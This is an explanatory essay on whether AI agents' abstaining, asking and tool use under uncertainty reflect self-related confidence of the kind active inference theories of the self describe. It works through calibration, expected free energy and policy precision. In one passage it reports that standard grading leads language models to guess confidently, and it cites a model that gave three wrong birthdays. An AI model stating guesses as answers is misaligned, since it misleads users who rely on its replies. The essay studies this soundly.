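# Abstaining, asking for help and gathering information under uncertainty: do AI agents act on confidence about themselves?

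## How AI agents act on uncertainty, and why it bears on theories of the self

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions over several steps. Many agents are language models with access to tools such as a search engine or a company database. Others are reinforcement-learning systems, which learn by trial and error from a reward. Both kinds often have to act without knowing enough, and they sometimes hold back, pass the matter on, or try to find out more. Some theories of the self, and of consciousness, give a central role to an agent's confidence in its own beliefs and plans. If that sort of confidence causes an AI agent to hold back or ask, the agent has something those theories count as part of being a self.

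Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI agent when the warranty on their dishwasher runs out. The agent could *answer* with a date. It could *abstain*, declining to answer or act when an answer or action was available, for instance by saying it does not know. It could *delegate*, passing the question to the service department or another AI system. It could ask a *clarifying question*, such as which of two dishwashers the customer means. Or it could make a *tool call* to look up the purchase in the order records. Clarifying questions and tool calls are both forms of *information gathering*, which means acting to learn something before committing. Another form is *exploration*, in which an agent tries an action whose result it cannot yet predict, such as opening an unfamiliar door in a game, because the result may help it choose better later.

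Abstention covers more than admitting ignorance. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, lists five kinds of wording: a model may say that it cannot assist, dispute the question, set out several views without choosing one, add a cautious disclaimer because of some risk, or decline for lack of knowledge or certainty. Only the last mentions the model's own uncertainty. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may know the chemistry very well, so a count of refusals is a poor measure of confidence unless they are sorted by kind.

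Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, survey agents that use uncertainty to control what they do. They rank abstaining as the basic strategy, then working out the source of the confusion (a gap in knowledge, a limit of ability or an ambiguous request), and at the top, learning to ask the questions that will reduce uncertainty most. In the dishwasher example, the right action depends on the source of the confusion. If the customer owns two, the agent should ask which one. If the customer owns only one and the agent lacks the date, it should check the order records. The agent could not choose between these actions from a single confidence score.

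In some of the systems in this survey, a separate program computes an uncertainty score from the model's output and triggers a response when the score passes a fixed threshold. Confidence causes the behavior in these systems because an engineer connected the two. In other systems, further training shapes the model's own choice of response, and it is much less clear what drives that choice.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

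A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Developers first *pretrain* the model on a very large body of text, adjusting it to give more probability to the tokens that actually follow. When the text is a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the letters A to D can serve as a measure of how sure the model is of each answer, called *token-probability confidence*. One can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, which gives *verbal confidence*. The model generates that reply as tokens too, and it may not match the probabilities behind the answer.

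Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The variation suggests that the model had spread its probability over many dates, so it was in a sense uncertain, but it still did not abstain.

After pretraining, developers *post-train* the model. They train it further on examples of good replies, and they use reinforcement learning to make replies more probable when human raters or automatic graders score them highly. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring encourages guessing. If a right answer gets one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero, then a guess with any chance of being right beats abstaining. They propose penalizing wrong answers and telling the model the penalty. If a mistake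 loses nine points, answering beats abstaining only when the model is more than 90% confident, because at 90% the expected gain and expected loss are both 0.9 points. A model that is 70% sure should answer under the usual scoring and abstain under the penalty. How often an agent abstains depends on what its training rewarded as well as on how sure it is.

A model becomes an agent when a surrounding program turns some of its text into actions. Zhang and colleagues refer to a cycle of thought, action and observation. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a search query. The program runs the search and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The model produces answers, refusals, clarifying questions and search queries in the same way, as strings of tokens. This design does not require a separate step in which the model consults its confidence and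 then chooses. Training may have built such a step into the network, or it may only have made clarifying questions more probable after certain kinds of request.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When calibration is perfect, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination*, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

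A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to distinguish one case from another, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100, and the forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) gives an example of the reverse, a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 88%, which is too high, but its confidence scores distinguish every error from the correct answers.

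The difference matters a great deal for abstention. If this overconfident model answers only when its confidence is above 70%, it gives all of its right answers and withholds all of its wrong ones. A model that is also right 80% of the time but reports 80% confidence on every question would answer everything under the same rule, including the questions it gets wrong, and would answer nothing if the threshold were 90%. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) notes that answering only above a confidence threshold depends on discrimination. The standard measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. Calibration still matters for choosing the threshold. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out that discrimination can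 be perfect even when every wrong answer has 99% confidence, in which case a 90% threshold would stop none of the errors.

Post-training affects calibration and discrimination differently, at least in the cases compared so far. The token probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4 were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that this is because the automatic graders in such training tend to favor confident replies. Discrimination may survive better. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe a comparison of Llama 3 models with and without post-training. Discrimination was nearly the same in both, apart from a slight loss relative to task performance, which was larger on science questions. On this evidence, an agent that sounds far too confident could still have a signal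 good enough for deciding when to abstain.

### Active inference in plain words

Active inference is a theory, developed largely by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, on which agents perceive and act by updating a probabilistic model and choosing the plans that the model favors. Suppose someone walks into a dark kitchen for a glass of water, and there is a chair somewhere in the way. The chair's position is a *hidden state*, which the person can only infer, and the sounds and touches that hint at it are *observations*. The person's *generative model* is the set of probabilities that specify how likely each observation is given each state, how states change (partly through the person's own actions), and how likely each state was before any observation. In this theory, a *belief* is a probability of this kind. Limanowski and Friston (2018), in *‘Seeing the Dark’*, say explicitly that they do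 not mean belief in the everyday sense.

A *policy* in active inference is a candidate sequence of actions, such as walking straight to the sink or switching on the light first. (In most of machine learning, the same word means the rule by which an agent chooses its actions.) The agent scores each policy by its *expected free energy*, which is lower when the agent expects outcomes it prefers and informative observations. Switching on the light brings no water, but it shows where the chair is. Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, adds that when an agent is confident in its model and expects to learn about the same amount from every policy, it chooses by its preferences. Someone who already knows where the chair is will leave the light off. The shop's agent similarly chooses between giving a date at once and checking the records first, which is a large part of why the comparison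 with AI is tempting.

*Precision* is the estimated reliability of a signal or belief. In the dark, sight has low precision and touch has high precision, so someone trying to locate a chair should rely more on touch. Deane cites experiments in which people judged depth from two visual cues and gave each cue close to the weight its reliability warranted. Plans can have precision too. *Policy precision* is an agent's confidence in its own evaluation of what to do, and it sets how strongly that evaluation determines the agent's choice.

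Deane extends the theory to the self, arguing that phenomenal consciousness, the fact that there is something it is like to be a creature, rests on a system's "estimation of the precision of its own action model". The creature continually estimates how well its actions bring about the outcomes it needs, over spans from a single movement to its life in general, and uses the estimate to adjust what it does next. Deane calls this "subjective valuation", subjective because the creature can be overconfident or underconfident about its own control. Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Deeply Felt Affect*, use the same quantity to explain why some states feel good and others bad. According to *Losing Ourselves*, the estimate might come from the agent tracking how fast its errors are shrinking. When progress is faster or slower than expected, the agent changes how much it relies on the model behind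 its plan.

Not every active inference account of consciousness gives confidence about oneself this role. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) identifies a much weaker core commitment, that the contents of consciousness cannot change without a change in the inferred state of the body, brain or world. That commitment includes no claim about confidence about oneself. Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025), in *A beautiful loop*, do propose a model that controls precision at every level of the system, but they distinguish the resulting self-knowledge from self-consciousness. Evidence about self-related confidence in AI agents therefore bears mainly on accounts like Deane's.

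### The argument under test

Put together, the case for seeing something self-like in an AI agent's hesitation has four premises:

1. Some active inference accounts tie selfhood or experience to confidence in one's own beliefs and plans, where that confidence guides action.
2. When an AI agent abstains or asks, an internal estimate of confidence causes it to do so.
3. That estimate is about the agent itself, meaning its own knowledge, abilities or plans.
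4. The estimate guides action in the way that expected free energy describes.

**Conclusion:** such agents give self-related confidence the role that these accounts require.

The conclusion is about a role, so a reader could accept it and still deny that any AI agent has a self or experiences anything. They could reject accounts like Deane's, or hold that those accounts require more than this role. Deane's account, for example, concerns an agent's control over the outcomes that keep a body alive, and a shop's warranty assistant has no living body.

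Premise 1 depends on reading the theories correctly. The other three are empirical, and they can fail separately. Suppose a customer who owns two dishwashers asks about "my dishwasher", and the agent asks which one is meant. The agent may not be using a confidence estimate at all. It may be using one that concerns only the request, which is ambiguous to any reader, however much that reader knows. Or it may estimate its own ignorance but use the estimate crudely, asking whenever its confidence falls below a fixed cut-off, without weighing what it would learn against what the customer wants. In that last case, the agent would satisfy premises 2 and 3 but not premise 4.

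The main rival explanation is that the behavior comes from *learned heuristics*, trained tendencies to respond to cues such as topic or wording without any estimate of the agent's own uncertainty in that case. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this explanation in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They found that an extra answer option can trigger abstention even when the option is an unrelated word. Observation alone will rarely distinguish the two explanations, because requests that ought to lower an agent's confidence, with obscure names or missing details, are also full of cues that training may have paired with caution. An agent that abstains more often on obscure questions therefore fits both. To separate them, an experimenter has to change either the agent's confidence or the wording while holding the other constant.

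## When expected free energy favors gathering information

The fourth premise was that an agent's confidence guides its actions as expected free energy describes. Testing this requires knowing what expected free energy would lead an agent to do, and where that differs from what any competent decision-maker would do.

### One score in two forms

The usual formula for the expected free energy of a policy, as van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024) give it in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (here without the subscripts for time), is:

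$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o|\pi)}\big[D_{KL}\big(q(s|o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s|\pi)\big)\big]}_{\text{epistemic value}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o|\pi)}\big[\ln p_C(o)\big]}_{\text{pragmatic value}}$$

- π is the policy, and G(π) is its score.
- s is the hidden state, and o is an observation the agent might receive.
- q(s|π) is what the agent believes about the state if it follows the policy, before it observes anything new. q(s|o,π) is what it would believe after observing o.
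- q(o|π) is how probable each observation is under the policy, by the agent's own forecast. The symbol 𝔼 means an average weighted by those probabilities.
- p_C(o) holds the agent's preferences. It has the form of a probability distribution, with more probability on the observations the agent prefers, and its logarithm plays the part of utility.
- D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For distributions a and b it is the sum of a × ln(a/b) over all the possibilities, and it is zero only when the two are identical.

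Epistemic value is therefore the average amount by which the policy's observations would change the agent's beliefs. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. Learning how a fair coin landed yields ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Both terms carry a minus sign because a lower score is better. The agent then picks a policy at random, with probabilities proportional to e to the power −G. (Versions that include policy precision multiply G by it first.)

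The other standard form is:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big(q(o|\pi)\,\|\,p_C(o)\big)}_{\text{risk}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s|\pi)}\big[H[p(o|s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Here p(o|s) is the probability of each observation given the state, and H is *entropy*, the amount of uncertainty in a distribution (the sum of −p × ln p). Risk is the distance between the observations the agent forecasts and the ones it prefers. Ambiguity is how unpredictable the observations would be even if the state were known. A screen of random static is highly ambiguous, because knowing everything about the room would not help predict the next pattern of dots.

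The two forms are equal because, on average, an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about the state by as much as knowing the state would reduce its uncertainty about the observation. Epistemic value therefore equals the agent's total uncertainty about the coming observation, U, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the state, which is the ambiguity, A. If V is the pragmatic value, writing out the divergence in the risk term gives −V − U. Adding the ambiguity gives −V − U + A, which equals −(U − A) − V, the first form. Champion, Bowman and colleagues prove the equality line by line in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, assuming that actions affect observations only through the state.

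### The rat and the cue

Expected free energy goes back to *Active inference and epistemic value* (Friston, Rigoli and colleagues, 2015), which illustrates it with a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze. One of two arms holds a reward, but the rat does not know which. A cue elsewhere in the maze shows which arm holds the reward, and once the rat enters an arm, it has to stay there. The rat visits the cue first and then takes the arm it indicates. According to Friston and colleagues, epistemic value generally dominates until there is nothing left to learn, and then preferences dominate.

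Van Oostrum and colleagues work through a numerical example of a version of the maze. The cue is always right, and the correct arm gives a reward 98% of the time. They score a reward at 3, no reward at 2 and a loss at 1. Entering an arm blindly is worth 2 on average, the same as staying in the middle, so only epistemic value differs between the moves. The cue provides 0.69 nats of information. An arm provides about 0.60, since the reward or loss indicates which arm was right, but by then it is too late to use the information.

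The resulting preference for the cue is slight. If we add up the reported probabilities, the agent goes to the cue first about 30% of the time, to each arm about 27% of the time, and otherwise stays in the middle. Its most probable two-step plan is to go to the cue and stay there, even though a second look adds no information. This happens because this version of the calculation scores every step using the beliefs the agent holds before its first move, so the second look gets the same 0.69 nats as the first. In practice, the agent makes a new plan after each step. Once it has seen the cue, epistemic value falls to zero everywhere and the arm with the reward becomes the most probable choice.

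### When should the shop's agent ask?

The shop's AI agent faces the same choice when a customer with two dishwashers asks about the warranty on "my dishwasher", which leaves two possible dates. Suppose giving a wrong date has a loss of 1, and abstaining has a loss of 0.3 because the customer then has to phone someone. Asking which dishwasher they mean has a loss of 0.2 because of the delay, but the answer identifies the right date. The agent's confidence is the probability it gives to the more likely dishwasher.

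| Confidence | Expected loss if it answers | If it abstains | If it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

At a confidence of 0.55, the agent should ask, or abstain if it cannot ask, while at 0.95 it should answer. It should switch from asking to answering at 0.80, where guessing and asking both have an expected loss of 0.20. If it cannot ask, it should switch from abstaining to answering at 0.70.

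This is ordinary decision theory, which uses probabilities and losses and needs no epistemic term. Asking is worthwhile only because the reply lets the agent avoid a loss. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives the general rule, which comes from Ronald Howard's work on decisions in the 1960s. The value of information is the expected result of acting with it minus the expected result of the best action without it. Howard pictured this value as the most a person would pay a clairvoyant. At 0.55 confidence, the clairvoyant would save the agent 0.30 (not 0.45, because the agent could always abstain), and at 0.95 only 0.05. The agent should ask when this value exceeds the loss from asking.

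The rule also covers unreliable replies. If the customer confuses the two machines one time in five, the agent will still give the wrong date 20% of the time after asking. Asking then has an expected loss of 0.20 for the question plus 0.20 for the remaining errors. With its confidence unchanged at 0.55, the agent should now abstain because the question would help less.

### A price per nat

To use Howard's rule, an agent has to work out what it would do after every possible reply. That is easy with two dishwashers but takes a lot of computation over a long task. A planner could reduce the computation by ignoring that it will learn from replies. It would never ask, because it would treat a question as costing 0.20 and leaving it with the same choice as before. Wei shows that planning with expected free energy, in its standard form, amounts to using this naive planner with a bonus for information.

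The bonus depends on an exchange rate between information and loss. At a confidence of 0.55, the customer's reply would yield 0.69 nats, and at 0.95 it would yield 0.20. If each nat is worth 0.40, the bonus is 0.28 in the first case and 0.08 in the second. Asking adds a loss of 0.20, so the agent asks only in the first case. At this rate, the agent switches at a confidence of 0.80, which is the correct threshold. Any rate between about 0.29 and 1.01 would give the right choice in both rows of the table.

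In active inference, the strength of the agent's preferences determines how much reward information is worth, so this value isn't set separately. If the agent's preferences are proportional to e to the power of λ times reward, then, as Wei derives, one nat is worth 1/λ units of reward. A value of 0.40 therefore corresponds to a λ of 2.5. The stronger the preferences, the less the agent values information for its own sake, and an agent with weak preferences may do little except gather it.

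The weight of 0.40 per nat works here because it suits these losses. If all the losses double, so that a wrong date counts as 2, abstaining as 0.60 and asking as 0.40, decision theory gives the same choices as before. But the reply still yields only 0.69 nats, and its bonus of 0.28 is now smaller than the loss from asking, so an agent with a fixed weight abstains at 0.55 confidence when it should ask. Nats also don't track usefulness very well. Under the original losses, the confused customer's reply at 0.55 yields 0.19 nats and would reduce the expected loss by 0.10, while the reliable customer's reply at 0.95 yields 0.20 nats and would reduce it by only 0.05.

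The discrepancy is larger when the information is irrelevant to the task. If the agent's model includes the color of the customer's kitchen, with eight equally likely colors, asking about it yields 2.08 nats, three times as much as asking which dishwasher they mean. Wei warns that information can distract an agent from its task in this way unless its preferences are strong enough. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, see the same property as an advantage, because they consider it a form of curiosity when an agent looks for more information than its task requires.

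*Sophisticated Inference* also introduces a recursive version of expected free energy, in which the agent considers what it would believe and do after each observation. This corrects the naive planner's failure to do so but keeps the bonus, so the agent counts the benefit of the reply twice. At a confidence of 0.90, answering has an expected loss of 0.10 and asking has a loss of 0.20. At 0.40 per nat, the bonus for the reply is 0.13, which lowers the score for asking to 0.07, so the agent asks when it should answer.

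### Reward planning gathers information too

Friston and colleagues argue in *Sophisticated Inference* that the epistemic term adds a great deal, even if decision theory already tells the agent when to ask. They recast the maze as a gambling machine with three arms. One side arm wins, the other loses, and the middle arm pays nothing but reveals which side arm wins. The player cannot switch after committing to a side arm. The paper describes the game as designed to confound agents that follow Bayesian decision theory, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff.

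That holds only for sequences fixed in advance. "Pull the middle arm, then pull whichever side arm it indicates" is also a plan, and it has a higher expected reward than the rest. If a win is worth +1, a loss is worth −1, and the indicated arm wins 98% of the time, a blind choice is worth 0 on average and following the cue is worth 0.96. An agent that maximizes only reward will therefore look at the cue if its plans can depend on what it sees.

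Planners of this kind are standard in reinforcement learning. The agent treats its own beliefs as part of the situation, works out how each observation would change them, and chooses the action with the highest expected total future reward. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, concludes that valuing information is not a distinctive prediction of the theory, because it arises in any sequence of decisions where learning something now improves later choices.

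Simulations can make the epistemic term look essential if they compare it with a planner that ignores the value of information. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (Kouw, 2026) reports 200 trials of the maze. The expected free energy agent visited the cue every time and reached the rewarding arm in the minimum of two steps, while a planner called Q-MDP reached that arm in 82% of trials. Q-MDP plans as if all its uncertainty will vanish after the next move anyway, so it assigns no value to gathering information. Its failures show that this is a mistake, but a planner that calculated the reward from using the cue would have avoided it.

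A defender can reply that full planning over beliefs is intractable for most real problems, and that a bonus for information is a good substitute. Wei gives this some mathematical support with a proof that the planner with the bonus has a smaller worst-case shortfall from the ideal reward planner than the naive planner does. But the proof needs strong assumptions, including that every step yields at least 2 nats of information, and a question with two possible replies can never yield more than 0.69. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) shows that with exact beliefs and infinitely strong preferences, standard active inference maximizes reward only one step ahead, while the recursive version does so over any finite number of steps. An agent with infinitely strong preferences gives up no reward for information itself, so the recursive agent visits the cue only for the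 reward it leads to.

If an AI agent asks when unsure and answers when confident, that is not evidence that it minimizes expected free energy in particular, because ordinary planning for reward would lead to the same behavior.

### Does the epistemic term follow from anything deeper?

The case for active inference would be stronger if its epistemic term followed from a basic principle, so that every agent of the relevant kind had to seek information. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, set out the usual argument. In active inference, perception minimizes *variational free energy*, which is low when the agent's beliefs predict its observations well and stay close to what it believed before. Action follows the agent's beliefs about its own behavior. A creature that did not expect to choose policies with low free energy would therefore choose other policies,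 and so would not minimize free energy. Any creature that does minimize free energy must then expect to do so in the future.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept that some future quantity is needed but ask why it should be expected free energy. When they extend variational free energy to future observations in the most direct way, the result penalizes changes in belief, as it does in perception. If the agent also updates its beliefs exactly, the expression reduces to pragmatic value, and the customer's 0.69 nats do not count. To get expected free energy, one has to subtract the expected information gain, so the epistemic term is, in their words, "present by construction".

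One reply, from Parr and Friston, treats future observations as further hidden states, so that one free energy covers both past and future, and arrives at the same beliefs about which policy to follow. Millidge and colleagues instead replace expected free energy with the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it wants, which contains the same epistemic term. Kouw gets the term by requiring that the agent's plans yield some minimum amount of information. The calculation then determines the weight on information, where a weight of 1 gives back expected free energy and a weight of 0 removes the drive to explore. All three approaches produce an agent that seeks information, but each needs an assumption that the others don't.

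Champion and colleagues find that the problem remains open. The version of expected free energy given above, with preferences over observations, yields all the common forms of the formula but has no rigorous justification so far. A version with preferences over hidden states has a justification but yields only some of the forms. The two kinds of preference are also not interchangeable. Suppose there are two states, and the agent's sensor reports the right one 60% of the time. No preference over states could make the agent want one report 80% of the time, because one state would need a "probability" of 2 and the other −1. A more recent derivation from physics, by Friston and others, unites the different forms, but only for systems with almost no random fluctuation, whose observations reveal the state nearly perfectly. These conditions rarely hold for an agent that depends on customers' replies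 or search results.

The meaning of the term is open to dispute. *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?* (Ortega and Braun, 2015) points out that such terms can also be read as measuring the resources used to process information, which an agent with limited resources has to keep down.

Gershman raises a related difficulty. Psychologists had long studied people who choose whichever question yields the most information by Bayes' theorem, and expected free energy matches that rule only if the agent's updated beliefs are exact and its policy fully determines what it will observe. The second condition is very restrictive, because an agent that knows in advance what it will observe learns nothing from observing it, and both quantities are zero. Outside this special case, expected free energy also includes the entropy of the coming observations, so the agent prefers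 observations that are predictable as well as informative. In the dishwasher example, the customer's reply yields 0.69 nats of information but also has 0.69 nats of entropy, so the two terms cancel and the question gets no credit.

The standard answer is to replace the agent's forecast in that second term with its preferences, as in the formula at the start of this section. If the agent has no preference between the two replies, the cancellation disappears and asking scores well again. This works, but it makes the theory's predictions depend on the preferences attributed to the agent.

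An engineer can still build an agent that uses expected free energy, and training might produce one. But no one has proven that an agent must work this way merely because it persists or perceives, so experiments have to establish whether a given AI agent does.

### When "as if" is not enough

The dependence on preferences creates a more serious problem for anyone testing an AI agent, because a choice that looks like a mistake may be right under the agent's own preferences. An agent that answers at a confidence of 0.55 seems to violate the table, but answering was the right choice if the agent assigns a loss above 0.45 to both abstaining and asking. An agent that asks at 0.95 may assign almost no loss to asking. Gershman notes that one can always write utilities as log probabilities, so with enough freedom in choosing preferences, an observer can describe almost any behavior as minimizing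 expected free energy.

The description can fit even when the agent has no beliefs. An agent might ask a question whenever a message contains the words "my dishwasher" because its training paired those words with questions. An observer could assign it a confidence of 0.55 and the costs in the table, and the formula would fit every case seen so far. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) makes the general point that a free-energy expression for a system is not evidence that the system has an explicit generative model, updates beliefs or minimizes free energy.

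Some supporters of active inference accept this. Parr and Friston call the generative model "implicit" and compare free energy to a Lagrangian, the expression from which physicists derive how a system moves. A thrown ball follows the path derived from its Lagrangian without calculating anything. This is a reasonable way to describe behavior, but it is not enough for accounts like Deane's, in which the creature's estimate of its own control must help guide what it does next.

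The description becomes testable once the observer fixes the preferences in advance. Suppose the penalties are always 1 for a wrong answer, 0.3 for abstaining and 0.2 for asking. Then the agent should stop asking when its confidence is above 0.80, and abstain below 0.70 when it cannot ask. At 0.55, it should switch from asking to abstaining if it learns that this customer often confuses the two machines. The agent that responds to the words "my dishwasher" fails all these tests. An agent with a real confidence estimate and a fixed cut-off at 0.80 passes the first test but fails the last, because it keeps asking a customer whose replies hardly help.

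For "it minimizes expected free energy" to mean more than "it behaves as if it did", the agent therefore has to compute the following, though not necessarily in words or in any single place:

1. A probability for each way things might be, which changes with the evidence.
2. For each available action, a forecast of what it might observe and how each observation would change those probabilities.
3. Costs or preferences that stay the same from one case to the next, unless something changes the stakes.
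4. A comparison of the actions that combines all of these and causes the choice, so that altering one of them inside the agent shifts its behavior in the predicted direction.

An agent that met all four conditions would be weighing the value of information, but it might still be an ordinary reward planner rather than an agent that minimizes expected free energy. To test this, an experimenter could offer it information that cannot change what it does, such as the color of the kitchen, in exchange for giving up a little reward. A reward planner will refuse, while an agent that minimizes expected free energy will accept if its model includes the color and it gives each nat of information enough weight relative to reward.

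## Confidence in one's own plans as part of a self-model

An agent that picks policies with probabilities proportional to e to the power −G usually follows the policy with the lowest G. How often it follows another depends on policy precision, which has been 1 in the calculations so far. In accounts like Deane's, an estimate of policy precision is at the core of the self, so it is important not to confuse policy precision with the uncertainty that makes a question worth asking.

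### Two roles for confidence

The rule for choosing a policy, as it appears in *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations*, a model of why some people hear voices, is:

$$P(\pi) = \sigma\big(-\gamma\, G(\pi)\big) = \frac{e^{-\gamma G(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{-\gamma G(\pi')}}$$

- P(π) is the probability that the agent follows policy π.
- G(π) is the policy's expected free energy, where lower is better.
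- γ is policy precision.
- σ is the *softmax* function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose that answering the customer with the dishwasher scores 1.0 and asking which machine they mean scores 1.5. The agent answers with probability 0.52 at a precision of 0.2, 0.62 at a precision of 1, and 0.98 at a precision of 8. At a precision of zero, it would ignore the scores and be equally likely to answer or ask.

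Uncertainty about which dishwasher the customer means has its effect earlier, inside the scores. Say the scores of 1.0 and 1.5 belong to an agent that is 95% confident which machine it is. If its confidence drops to 55%, the customer's reply yields 0.69 nats instead of 0.20, which improves the score for asking to about 1.0. The expected loss from giving a wrong date rises from 0.05 to 0.45. If one unit of loss counts as much as one nat, the score for answering worsens to 1.4. How often the agent asks now depends on both quantities:

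| Policy precision | Probability of asking when 95% sure of the dishwasher | When 55% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

An agent with high policy precision asks when it needs to and hardly ever otherwise. At a precision of 0.2, it asks about half the time whether or not it needs to. Low policy precision alone therefore makes the agent's choices more random without making it favor asking. It also makes the agent choose bad options more often. If the agent that is 95% sure also had the option of sending the customer to the wrong company, with a score of 3.0, it would choose that option 26% of the time at a precision of 0.2, 8% of the time at 1, and practically never at 8.

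Programs that run language models use the same formula to pick each token, with a setting called the *temperature* in place of 1/γ. A developer normally fixes the temperature in advance, so it doesn't depend on how well the model is doing. The formula is a theory of confidence only if the agent works out γ for itself.

### How an agent might estimate its precision

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2014), in *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*, looked for such an estimate in the human brain. People in a scanner played a game in which they could take a small offer, between 9 and 35 pence, or wait for one of 80 pence. Each game had four or eight turns, and as they passed, the large offer became less likely and the risk of losing everything grew.

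In the model, the player's precision is:

$$\gamma = \frac{\alpha}{1 - V}$$

Here V is the value the player expects from their current policy. It is zero if the outcomes they forecast match the ones they want, and negative otherwise. With α at 8, the researchers' starting assumption, precision is 8 for a perfect match, 4 if V is −1, and 2 if V is −3. Precision rises sharply when the player gets the 80 pence and drops when the small offer disappears. The model treats the attraction of varied outcomes as part of a policy's value, so here too exploration and precision are separate.

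This model fit the players' choices better than one in which they simply maximized expected utility. Its turn-by-turn estimates of precision also predicted activity in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons. This is decent evidence that people track something like policy precision, but it is less clear that they track precision rather than expected reward, because the two rise and fall together in this model. Schwartenbeck and colleagues see this correlation as an advantage, since it may explain why other researchers have linked dopamine to reward.

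The experiment also shows that policy precision need not be about the agent. After an hour of practice, a player whose offer disappears through bad luck understands the game as well as before, but their precision falls because they can no longer reach the goal. For a self-model, the agent would need an estimate that tracks how well it models its own actions.

### A simulated rat with good and bad moods

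Hesp and colleagues built an agent with an estimate of this kind. Their simulated rat runs many trials in a T-shaped maze like the one described earlier. It first has to learn which arm usually holds the reward, and then the reward moves to the other arm. Each trial goes roughly as follows:

1. The rat scores its possible routes by expected free energy, including routes that visit the cue first. It multiplies the scores by the precision it expects of its *action model*, the part of its generative model that predicts where its own actions lead.
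2. It moves, observes the result, and updates its beliefs about which route to take.
3. It compares those beliefs before and after. If the evidence has moved it toward routes it had scored well, its precision goes up. If the evidence has moved it toward routes it had scored badly, its precision goes down. Hesp and colleagues call this update *affective charge*.
4. From these changes the rat infers whether it is in a positive or a negative emotional state, or *valence*. The inferred state then sets the precision it expects at the start of the next trial.

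In a numerical example of the third step, two routes score 1.0 and 1.5 and precision is 1, so the rat begins with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. The average score, weighted by these probabilities, is 1.19. If what the rat sees moves the probabilities to 0.80 and 0.20, the average improves to 1.10, the charge is +0.09, and precision rises to about 1.1. If the probabilities instead move to 0.40 and 0.60, the average worsens to 1.30, the charge is −0.11, and precision falls to about 0.9.

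Unlike ordinary surprise, affective charge can be positive or negative. An unexpected reward and an unexpected loss can be equally surprising, but only the loss is evidence against the rat's plans. *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* had already proposed in 2013 that emotions feel good when free energy is falling and bad when it is rising. Hesp and colleagues tie the feeling to action and describe the quantity behind it as the agent's "subjective fitness".

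Early on, the rat checks the cue before choosing an arm. As it becomes certain where the reward is, it stops checking and goes straight there. After the reversal it finds its usual arm empty and starts checking the cue again. In the model, this happens because uncertainty about the location of the reward makes the cue attractive. That is a simpler explanation than a loss of confidence in itself, since the cue would become attractive even to a rat with no emotional states.

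The drop in precision, by contrast, makes the rat less likely to take whichever route scores best. Just after the reversal, that may still be the route to the old arm, in which case lower precision makes the rat more likely to try other routes, including the one to the cue. But once the cue has the best score, lower precision makes the rat *less* likely to visit it.

The inferred emotional state gives the rat a memory of how well its planning has been going. Hesp and colleagues' rat can therefore lower its confidence before it makes the next mistake, whereas a rat without this state would begin every trial with the same default precision and have to find out again that its plans were unreliable. This suggests that a better test than cue-checking would be to put the rat in a second maze, where the location of the old reward is irrelevant. If its confidence is about its own action model in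 general, a run of failures in the first maze should make it follow its plans less firmly in the second.

The simulation shows that a computer can carry out this kind of self-assessment, but not that animals do, because the researchers wrote the emotional state into the model. They present fitting the model to behavior and brain activity as the next step.

### From control to consciousness

Deane argues that an estimate like the rat's, in a system with enough levels, is the basis of consciousness. The argument starts from a creature's need to keep its temperature, blood chemistry and so on within limits. It does better if it acts before it reaches those limits, which biologists call *allostasis*. In active inference, the limits are expectations that the creature holds too firmly to revise, so someone who is overheating looks for shade instead of concluding that they are an animal that runs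 hot.

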